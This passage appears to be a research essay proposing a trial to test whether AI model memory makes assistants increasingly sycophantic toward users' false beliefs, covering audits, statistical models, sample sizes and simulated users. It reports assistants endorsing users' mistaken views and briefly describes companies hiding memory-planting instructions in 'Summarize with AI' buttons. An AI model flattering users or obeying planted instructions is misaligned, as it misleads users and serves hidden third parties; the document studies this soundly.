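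Some of these entries resemble the migraine remark. One records that the user "finds that marijuana helps them slow down", which preserves that this is the user's own impression. An entry classed as a belief records that the user "relies heavily on advice and recommendations from ChatGPT" because of money problems and limited access to doctors. An assistant could respond by taking extra care or by taking on the role of doctor, and the entry doesn't indicate which it should do.

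Most entries were faithful to what users had written. A GPT-4o judge rated 77 percent as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as reasonable inferences, and the rest as weakly supported or unsupported, though some of those may have come from uploaded files that weren't available to the judge. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. Dash and colleagues also found that the wording of an entry matched the user's history better when that history included memories from earlier conversations, and they suggest that old memories may shape new ones. This is only weak evidence, because matching against more text would raise the overlap anyway.

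Zaman and Hoque argue that ChatGPT turns passing symptoms into lasting traits. In one example, which they altered to protect the user's privacy, it recorded a "persistent dry cough". But symptoms seem to be a smaller part of the record than they imply, since symptoms were the main subject of 16 percent of the conversations that disclosed health information but only 4 percent of the corresponding memories. The supplement remark would belong to a more common category, lifestyle and wellness habits, which covers diet, exercise, sleep and supplements. It accounted for 496 entries, or 7 percent of everything saved.

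Both audits examined the entries that ChatGPT saved during conversations, and neither measured how those entries affected later answers. The audits did not cover the broader synthesis that ChatGPT now composes in the background. If that synthesis contains more about users' beliefs than the old list did, the 6 percent figure may be too low for today's ChatGPT.

Memory can also contain claims that didn't come from the user. CJR reports that in February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers found companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. The instructions told assistants to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. The researchers identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies, although finding a prompt doesn't prove that it worked. A supplement seller could do the same, and the migraine user might mistake the planted recommendation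 for the assistant's own opinion. Deleting a memory may not remove it, since Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found in July 2025 that assistants could sometimes bring back memories that users had deleted.

### What company logs could show

To find out whether a stored belief affected an answer, a researcher needs to know whether the belief was in the model's input. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) introduced "memory sources", which show users some of the saved memories and past chats that ChatGPT used to personalise a reply. But OpenAI warns that they "may not show every factor that shaped an answer", and that ChatGPT may have searched more chats than it lists. A donated chat history can likewise show that a user praised a supplement in March and got a favourable answer about it in May, but not whether the praise influenced the answer.

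A company that kept the full input for each answer and earlier versions of each user's profile could see whether "has tried a supplement" had become "relies on supplements", and whether that happened after the user said something new or after the system rewrote its own summary. It could also compare changes in how often the assistant agreed with users against the dates on which it replaced the model, which would avoid the confusion of April 2025.

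OpenAI could adapt an existing method to help test whether memory causes changes in an assistant's replies. Before releasing GPT-5.5, the company took real conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model regenerate the final reply, and labelled the results automatically. It could instead keep the model the same and remove the memory, replace it with another user's, or restore the version from six months earlier. Any consistent difference in the replies would come from the memory. The company would have to keep or reconstruct old memories, which conflicts with users' reasonable wish to have deleted information disappear.

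Staggered product launches provide another comparison. OpenAI released its 2026 memory system to paying users in the United States before other countries and free users, and free users' answers draw on fewer past chats. Paying users differ from free users in many ways, so OpenAI would learn more by first giving the feature to a random sample within each group. It already runs small randomised tests before releasing new models.

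Even complete logs would contain only what users typed, which may differ from what they believe. Someone may sound surer than they are because they want a quick answer, or express doubts to see how the assistant responds. If the migraine user stops mentioning the supplement, the logs wouldn't show whether they have given it up or take it every morning and no longer think to ask.

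## Designing an evaluation that could detect the drift

A researcher has to ask the migraine user outside the chat whether they still believe in the supplement, and has to control what the assistant remembers. Most of the methods for this already exist, and the design proposed here combines them. It tests the assistant alone, compares users whose assistant has memory with users whose assistant doesn't, and then interrupts the loop between user and assistant at a single stored opinion.

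### Replaying saved memories

Participants use an assistant for twelve sessions. After each session, the researchers save a copy of everything the memory system has stored about each participant. They load the copies into separate test accounts and ask a fixed set of questions that the participants never see. Using separate accounts prevents the memory system from storing the test questions as if the participant had asked them. The same version of the model answers every time, so apart from chance, any difference between the answers from session two and session twelve comes from the memory.

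The questions, such as "Does this supplement prevent migraines?", should have answers that don't depend on who is asking. PersistBench (Pulipaka et al.) uses only objective questions to test sycophancy, so none asks for an answer from the user's point of view. Each belief needs several differently worded questions, since a system may retrieve a memory for one wording and miss it for another. Some questions should cover participants' correct beliefs, because otherwise an assistant that contradicted everyone would score well.

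For scoring, the researchers can borrow the measure from *Recalling Too Well*, which counts how often a model that was right on its own switches to the user's mistake. They ask each question with four versions of the memory:

| What the model receives | What the difference from the user's own memory reveals |
|---|---|
| The user's own memory | (baseline for the other rows) |
| No memory | The whole effect of memory, including extra text and any instruction to personalise |
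| Another user's memory | How much depends on details about this particular user |
| The user's own memory with opinions removed | How much depends on stored opinions |

Suppose the assistant recommends the supplement in 60 percent of replies with the user's own memory, in 20 percent with no memory, and in 50 percent with the memory of another migraine patient who never mentioned supplements. Only 10 points of the 40-point increase would then depend on this user. The other 30 would come from having a migraine patient's details in the input, which would be missed by only comparing replies with and without the user's memory.

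*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), a study of a voice assistant for older adults, similarly compared the assistant's reuse of a participant's own information with its apparent reuse of other participants' information on the same subject. This comparison is needed because a conversation about memory loss will match almost anyone's notes on memory loss to some extent. The participant-specific effects were small.

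The swapped-in memory should come from a user who has discussed the same topics at about the same length and, ideally, has no recorded opinion on the question. A memory from someone who dislikes supplements would push the answer the other way and exaggerate the difference.

Opinions are hard to remove from a memory because an entry like "Manages migraines with supplements" records a user's habit but also hints at a belief. Even a clean deletion may have no effect, because the system might not have retrieved the opinion for that question. When Behnam and Wang changed only what was in the store, the text that reached the model stayed the same in 52.2 percent of cases. Researchers therefore need to log the model's full input for every answer to tell whether an opinion had no influence or never reached the model.

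### Asking users outside the chat

The researchers randomly assign participants to an assistant with memory on or off. Both groups get the same model and the same instructions about personalising replies, because differing instructions made some earlier comparisons hard to interpret.

Before the first session and after each one, participants rate how likely statements are to be true, from 0 to 100 percent, on a separate page that the assistant can't read. Some statements have known answers. Others concern future events, such as whether a price index will rise next month, so neither the participant nor the assistant can look up the answer. Once the answer is known, the researchers score each rating by its squared distance from the truth. Someone who is 70 percent sure of a false statement gets a penalty of 0.49, and someone who is 90 percent sure gets 0.81. Rising confidence in a true statement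 lowers the penalty, so the score doesn't count every increase in confidence as harm.

To see whether mistaken beliefs fade, the researchers have to recruit people who hold some. But people who give an extreme answer on one survey tend to give a milder one on the next, even if nothing has happened in between. Beliefs chosen for being confidently wrong will therefore seem to improve in both groups, and only the difference between the groups is evidence of an effect.

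The surveys could also affect the beliefs they measure. A person who has rated the supplement at 70 for five weeks may feel committed to that number. The researchers can check this by surveying a random subset of each group only at the beginning and end.

People also type their opinions into the current chat, so even an assistant without memory isn't an independent adviser. Comparing users whose assistant has memory with users whose assistant doesn't shows how much the memory slows correction, but not how much ordinary flattery does. Measuring that would take a third group, whose questions are reworded neutrally before the assistant answers them.

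### Withholding one opinion

If confidence rises more with memory on than with it off, memory caused the difference, but the influence might still run only one way, from user to assistant or from assistant to user. Testing for mutual reinforcement requires changing a single link between them and measuring the effect on both.

The researchers select participants who have memory turned on and whose stored memories include several opinions on the tracked statements. For each person, they randomly choose one of these opinions to withhold from the assistant for the rest of the trial and leave the others available. If the assistant and user are reinforcing each other's beliefs, the assistant should agree with the user less on that topic than on the others. The user's confidence in that opinion should then fall relative to their confidence in the others, the user should state it more weakly in later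 sessions, and the system should store a weaker version.

The researchers should block the opinion at retrieval and leave it in the memory store. If they deleted it, the system could save it again the next time the user mentioned it. They also need to block closely related memories, such as "distrusts migraine drugs", which could produce much the same answer.

Evaluators can measure a remembered opinion's immediate effect on answers by switching it on and off from one question to the next. Behnam and Wang worked out a schedule for this that reserves a few places in the model's input for randomly chosen memories. With 90 questions, two reserved places and 32 memories, each memory appears 5.6 times on average. If every draw is independent, about a third of the memories appear fewer than five times, which is too few to learn much about them. A balanced schedule shows each one five or six times.

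A third option is to freeze an opinion, so that the assistant always receives the version from the first session. If the user's confidence rises more when the system keeps updating the opinion than when it is frozen, the difference points to the user and the assistant influencing each other, as it did for the adding user in the earlier model.

### Separating drift from a level effect

Statisticians often analyse repeated measurements with a growth model, which fits a line to each person's results and compares the average lines of the groups. For one person after one session, it can take this form:

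*y* = β₀ + β₁·*s* + β₂·*M* + β₃·*M*·*s* + *u*₀ + *u*₁·*s* + *e*

Here *y* is the outcome, such as the assistant's unwarranted agreement or the user's confidence in a false statement. *s* is the number of sessions since the first, and *M* is 1 with memory on and 0 with memory off. The terms *u*₀ and *u*₁ give each person a separate starting point and slope, and *e* is the leftover error.

When *y* is the assistant's agreement, β₂ is the level effect after the first session. The memory-by-session interaction, β₃, measures the drift, which is how much faster agreement rises with memory than without it. Akbulut and colleagues tested the same kind of interaction for closeness and readiness to take advice.

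Leaving out β₂, the level term, would be a mistake. *How important is the linearity assumption in a sample size calculation* (Morgan, White and Frost, 2023) describes a standard model for medical trials in which both groups start from the same average and the treatment changes only the slope. That makes sense for a drug that slows a disease, if the first measurement comes before treatment. But memory may have much of its effect as soon as it exists, and a model without a level term would count some of that jump as drift.

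Even with β₂ included, a straight line can be misleading. Suppose agreement jumps by 0.22 between the first and second sessions and then stays flat. A line fitted to all twelve sessions would still rise by about 0.008 per session. Morgan and colleagues advise against this type of model when the effect isn't proportional to time. They cite a depression treatment for cancer patients that improved scores early and then sustained the improvement.

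Their most flexible alternative estimates a separate difference between the groups at every visit. It needs more data, but it would show whether the gap keeps widening after the first few sessions. It may not, since Geng and colleagues found that models' stated positions moved early under persuasion and then levelled off.

### How many people, for how long

Zhao and Edland (2021), in *Power formulas for mixed effects models with random slope and intercept*, give a formula for the number of people a trial needs in each group to detect a difference in slopes:

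*N* = 2 × (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [σ²(slopes) + σ²(error) / Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²] / Δ²

Δ is the difference in slopes that the trial should be able to detect. The two *z* values depend on the risks of a false alarm and a missed effect that the researchers accept. They are 1.96 and 0.84 for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. The sum Σ(*t* − *t̄*)² measures how widely the sessions are spread around their average, and it grows quickly as a trial gets longer.

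Nobody has measured the other values for this problem, so take some plausible ones. Let the error have a standard deviation of 1, let individual slopes have a standard deviation of 0.05, and let memory add 0.02 per session. By the twelfth session, memory would have added 0.22 standard deviations, a modest effect. For sessions one to twelve the spread is 143, so

*N* = 2 × 7.85 × (0.0025 + 1/143) / 0.0004 ≈ 372.5

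or about 372 people per group (373 after rounding up). With only five sessions the spread is 10, and the trial needs about 4,000.

| When the researchers measure | Spread | People per group | Chat sessions in both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions 1 to 5 | 10 | 4,023 | 40,230 |
| Sessions 1 and 12 only | 60.5 | 747 | 17,928 |
| Sessions 1 to 12 | 143 | 373 | 8,952 |
| Sessions 1 to 24 | 1,150 | 133 | 6,384 |

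A short trial therefore needs almost eleven times as many people as the twelve-session trial and more than four times as many chat sessions in total. The length of the trial matters more than how often people are measured. Measuring people only twice, at the start and end of twelve sessions, takes far fewer people than measuring them five times in a row.

Under the same formula and the values assumed here, a trial like Akbulut and colleagues', with about 330 people per group and five sessions, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.07 or more per session. The additional changes they reported with memory were mostly between 0.02 and 0.05. Their trial is therefore good evidence against fast drift but provides little evidence about slow drift.

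The assumed values could easily be wrong. If memory adds 0.01 per session instead of 0.02, the twelve-session trial needs about 1,490 people per group. Zhao and Edland also warn that a treatment can make people's slopes vary more, because people respond to it differently. Memory could well do this if it pushes some users past a tipping point but not others. If the slopes in the memory group had a standard deviation of 0.1, the trial would need 520 people per group. A pilot study could replace these guesses with estimates. *Power and sample-size calculations for trials that compare slopes over time* presents a software command, slopepower, that estimates the variation from existing data and then accounts for the planned schedule and expected dropout.

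### What each outcome would look like

The next table shows what the trial should find in each case. The confidence figures are invented and are for a false statement that participants are 70 percent sure of at the start. They are based on the assumption that people partly correct themselves when the assistant has no memory.

| Pattern | Assistant's unwarranted agreement | Confidence, memory off | Confidence, memory on | After researchers withhold the opinion |
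|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Same with and without memory | 70 to 50 | 70 to 50 | Nothing changes |
| Level effect only | Higher with memory, by a steady amount | 70 to 50 | 70 to 50 | Agreement falls equally in early and late sessions |
| Drift, belief unaffected | Gap widens with each session | 70 to 50 | 70 to 50 | Agreement falls, most in late sessions |
| Amplification | Higher with memory; gap widens if reinforcement is mutual | 70 to 50 | 70 to 85 | Agreement falls and confidence stops rising |
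| Slowed correction | Higher with memory; gap steady or widening | 70 to 50 | 70 to 62 | Agreement falls and confidence fades faster |

Amplification and slowed correction look alike if researchers report only the interaction. When *y* is the user's confidence, β₃ is positive in both cases, at about 3.2 points per session for amplification and 1.1 for slowed correction. The slope in the memory group, β₁ + β₃, differs in sign: it is about +1.4 for amplification and −0.7 for slowed correction.

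If some users become more confident while others correct themselves, the two changes could cancel out in the average. So the researchers should also split the results by starting confidence and count how many people end up more than, say, 90 percent confident.

### Things that can imitate drift

Companies replace their models often, so a trial on a live product would mix changes in memory with changes in the model. To see which change matters, researchers can run the memories saved at session two through the model used at session twelve, and the reverse. They also need to keep the model that writes the memories the same throughout. If they can't keep a commercial model unchanged for three months, an open-weight model is safer.

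AI judges pose a similar problem. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) is a recent benchmark in which simulated users put pressure on an assistant over five messages and a judge scores the conversation. As one check, the researchers reran an older sycophancy test on 400 questions and had two models grade identical answers. GPT-4o counted 93 sycophantic changes of answer and Gemini 3.8 Flash counted 40, but only 29 were flagged by both. A trial that changed judges halfway through could therefore find a large trend in answers that hadn't changed. One judge should score everything at the end, in random order, without seeing the session number or the memory.

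A judge can give consistent scores and still confuse warmth with endorsement. For FIGS, the researchers had a model write 50 pairs of equally friendly replies. In each pair, one reply reached a justified conclusion and the other just endorsed the user. The emotional-validation scorer from another benchmark, ELEPHANT, flagged all 50 justified replies and 48 of the endorsing ones. The FIGS judge, which scores warmth separately, flagged none of the justified replies. Kelley and Riedl found that information about a user makes replies warmer, so a scorer like ELEPHANT's might report drift when the assistant had only become friendlier.

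Genuine changes of mind can look like capitulation. The FIGS researchers applied a measure that counts any change of side as a failure to 55 conversations in which the user produces good evidence partway through. The measure counted 25 failures, but the FIGS judge decided that 14 of those were not capitulation. In a long trial, a new study of the supplement might come out in week six and give everyone a reason to change their minds. Randomisation spreads such events evenly between the groups, but the researchers should still keep a dated record of the evidence on every statement.

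Users may also change their minds while the memory stays the same. *PAIR* (2026), which tested a companion that responds to people's emotions, reports that nine participants either described corrections that didn't last or eventually stopped correcting the companion. If the migraine user gives up on the supplement and the assistant keeps recommending it, the assistant is agreeing with the user's stored opinion but not their current one. The researchers should score agreement with both, because otherwise they could mistake the effect of an outdated memory for drift or independence.

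The length and topics of people's messages also change over time. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) describes a 14-day deployment of the same companion in which participants' messages got about 4.3 percent shorter each day, while their ratings of the companion's helpfulness rose. At that rate, messages on the last day would be little more than half as long as on the first, and the memory system would have less to store. One remedy is to start each session with a short assigned conversation about one of the tracked statements, in random order, and then let participants talk about whatever they like.

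Dropout makes the estimates less precise and can also bias them. By the formula above, someone who leaves after five sessions supplies only about a tenth as much information about their own slope as someone who finishes. The people who leave may also be the ones the assistant contradicted, in which case the remaining data would make the assistant look more agreeable, and its users more content, than they were. Paying people to complete the surveys even if they stop chatting would at least keep their beliefs in the data.

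Finally, participants will probably work out which group they are in. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot, people whose chatbot had memory noticed it, and some in the other group wished theirs had it too. Knowing that an assistant remembers them might make people trust it more, even if its answers were identical. Adding a smaller group whose assistant remembers their job and projects but not their opinions would help separate the effect of that trust from the effect of remembering opinions.

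### What simulated users can and can't replace

Simulated users are much cheaper than 746 people, and FIGS offers some evidence that the choice of simulator hardly matters. Three simulators, from the default DeepSeek model to the stronger GPT-6 Astra, each talked to three assistants in 100 sycophancy scenarios. The failure rates barely moved:

| Assistant | Sycophancy failures across the simulators | Failures to respond properly to feelings, default simulator | Same, GPT-6 Astra as simulator |
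|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 38–42% | 17% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67–72% | 40% | 63% |
| GLM 5.3 | 57–64% | 10% | 31% |

The stable sycophancy rates offer only limited reassurance because every simulator was a model following the same plan, which set out what the user wanted and what pressure to apply in each message. The rates show that sycophancy depends little on which model delivers the plan, but they don't show whether a person would elicit similar rates. The other columns show that other results can depend heavily on the simulator, even with a shared plan.

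Simulators do less well when compared with real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in tasks that researchers usually give to simulators. On an index of similarity to human behaviour, people scored 92.7 out of 100 and the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0. The simulators were too cooperative, and when the assistant made a mistake they tended to change course without objecting. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) likewise found simulators more polite than people and more likely to ask questions.

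The most relevant difference between real and simulated users is how they react to agreement. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) compared users' next messages with simulated ones in 1,777 real ChatGPT conversations where the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5 percent of challenges and 8.2 percent of endorsements. A simulator running on GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1 percent of each.

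That simulator's responses depended more on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim that an AI judge considered false, real users objected 12 percent of the time and simulated users objected 58 percent of the time, even though the beliefs were supposedly their own. In a simulated version of the migraine conversations, the user might correct the assistant for agreeing about the supplement, breaking a loop that would continue with a real user. Other simulators came closer to real behavior. Claude Opus 5.5 distinguished between challenges and endorsements about as much as real people did, though it objected far more often overall. Researchers need to check a simulator against real people before relying on it in a trial.

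Researchers can use simulated users to test the evaluation before recruitment begins. They can script histories in which an opinion grows stronger over twelve sessions, stays the same or fades. If the evaluation misses a drift they planted, or finds one where they planted none, they should fix it before spending money on participants. They also need more than one reply per session. In FIGS, overall sycophancy rates moved by only 3 to 5 points across three runs, but just 49 to 62 percent of individual scenarios got the same verdict every time, so researchers would learn almost nothing about a particular user from a single reply per session.

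FIGS doesn't cover relationships that span many sessions, because nothing carries over from one conversation to another. Its conversations do get worse as they go on. Of the sycophantic sentences its judge quoted, 94 percent came after the first reply. But the simulated user also presses harder as the conversation continues, which may explain the change.

### Borrowing from benchmarks of changing memories

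Several newer benchmarks extend over many sessions and could supply methods that FIGS lacks. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 234 scenarios, each about 18 or 38 sessions long, in which facts and decisions change. Each question has a hidden list of possible answers, including the current one and an outdated one, so the scoring can distinguish outdated answers from other wrong answers. Some scenarios test for the opposite error, in which a system discards an old answer that is still correct.

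Existing systems did badly on these deliberately difficult scenarios. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of the established memory systems gave the current answer 19.9 percent of the time. Giving the model the entire history was no better, at 14.9 percent, and 64 percent of its answers were outdated. Fan and colleagues' own system, which marks facts as replaced when new ones arrive, reached 36.3 percent.

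An evaluation of drift could use the same scoring for a user who has changed their mind. But these scenarios concern things like budgets and purchase decisions, where the user's latest statement is correct because the user made it. A user's latest opinion can be false, so an assistant could get full marks for tracking the migraine user's views while its own answers drifted.

*Some Memories Must Fade* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) provides longer histories, following 909 synthetic users for 700 to 1,500 days each. It labels every fact with how long it stays valid. A profession may last for years, while today's lunch should soon drop out. The test questions check whether a system recalls a fact while it is valid and answers "Unknown" afterwards. According to the paper's comparison, earlier benchmarks such as LongMemEval test changed facts but not facts that expire without correction. The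 migraine remark might be a fact that expires this way, since a good week in March is weak evidence about the following year.

They generated the histories because privacy limits the collection of real ones, and usually nobody knows whether an old memory is still true. But in their main experiments they replaced the details with placeholders such as "FRUIT_4" to stop models from guessing. This is sensible for testing recall, but it can't test flattery because a model has no view about FRUIT_4 that it could abandon to please someone.

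Two benchmarks of sycophancy with memory, one by Xiang and colleagues and one in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, have the opposite gap. They test whether a model gives in to a stored opinion, but neither follows that opinion through many rounds of use and revision. Combining the long histories with false opinions and known answers would be a fairly cheap first step that could reveal drift in the assistant before anyone recruits participants.

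### The cost, and the people who stay wrong

If a session takes 20 minutes, the twelve-session trial needs about 3,000 hours of participants' time. The replays would require about 1.3 million replies for the memory group alone, with 20 questions, five replies to each, three versions of every user's memory and all twelve saved copies. The answers without memory are the same for everyone, so the researchers need only one set. Testing 100 users after sessions 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 would reduce the memory group's total to 150,000 and still cover the early sessions closely.

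The ethical problem is harder to reduce. Each week the researchers would record participants' false beliefs and leave them uncorrected, because correcting them would ruin the measurement. The researchers can reasonably answer that the assistant is behaving as it normally would and that millions of people already use one like it, but unlike a company that never measures its users' beliefs, they would know who is mistaken.

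The obvious precaution is to leave out beliefs that could hurt someone within three months. That excludes the migraine user, since no one with untreated migraines should spend a trial holding a false belief about a remedy. Claims about history, consumer products or future events are safer. But the results may then not apply to beliefs people care about deeply, which could be harder to strengthen or weaken.

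After session six, the researchers could also pick half of each person's false statements at random and explain, outside the chat, what is wrong with them. This would reduce the time participants spend misinformed. The assistant's memory would still contain the old opinions, so if those beliefs returned more with memory on than with memory off, that would show memory undoing the correction. The researchers would need to analyse the corrected statements separately, because a straight line would no longer fit the change in belief across sessions.

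Researchers need to agree in advance on a rule for serious cases, such as intervening when a participant plans to act on a false belief in a way that could harm them. The loop may be strongest in these participants, so the analysis should count each intervention as an outcome instead of dropping the person from the data.

Memory swaps raise a privacy problem because one participant's memory may mention an illness or a dispute with an employer, and the replies could repeat it. Researchers should therefore run the swaps only in the test accounts, remove names, and get consent from the people whose memories they use. They should not show the output to any participant.

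When the trial ends, each participant should get a list of their own mistaken statements with the evidence against each one, and a reminder some weeks later. A general notice that "some of your answers were incorrect" won't be enough, because specific corrections worked much better in the debriefing studies. The researchers also have to correct or delete the opinions in the assistant's memory. Otherwise, a participant who keeps using the assistant could soon hear the old belief again.
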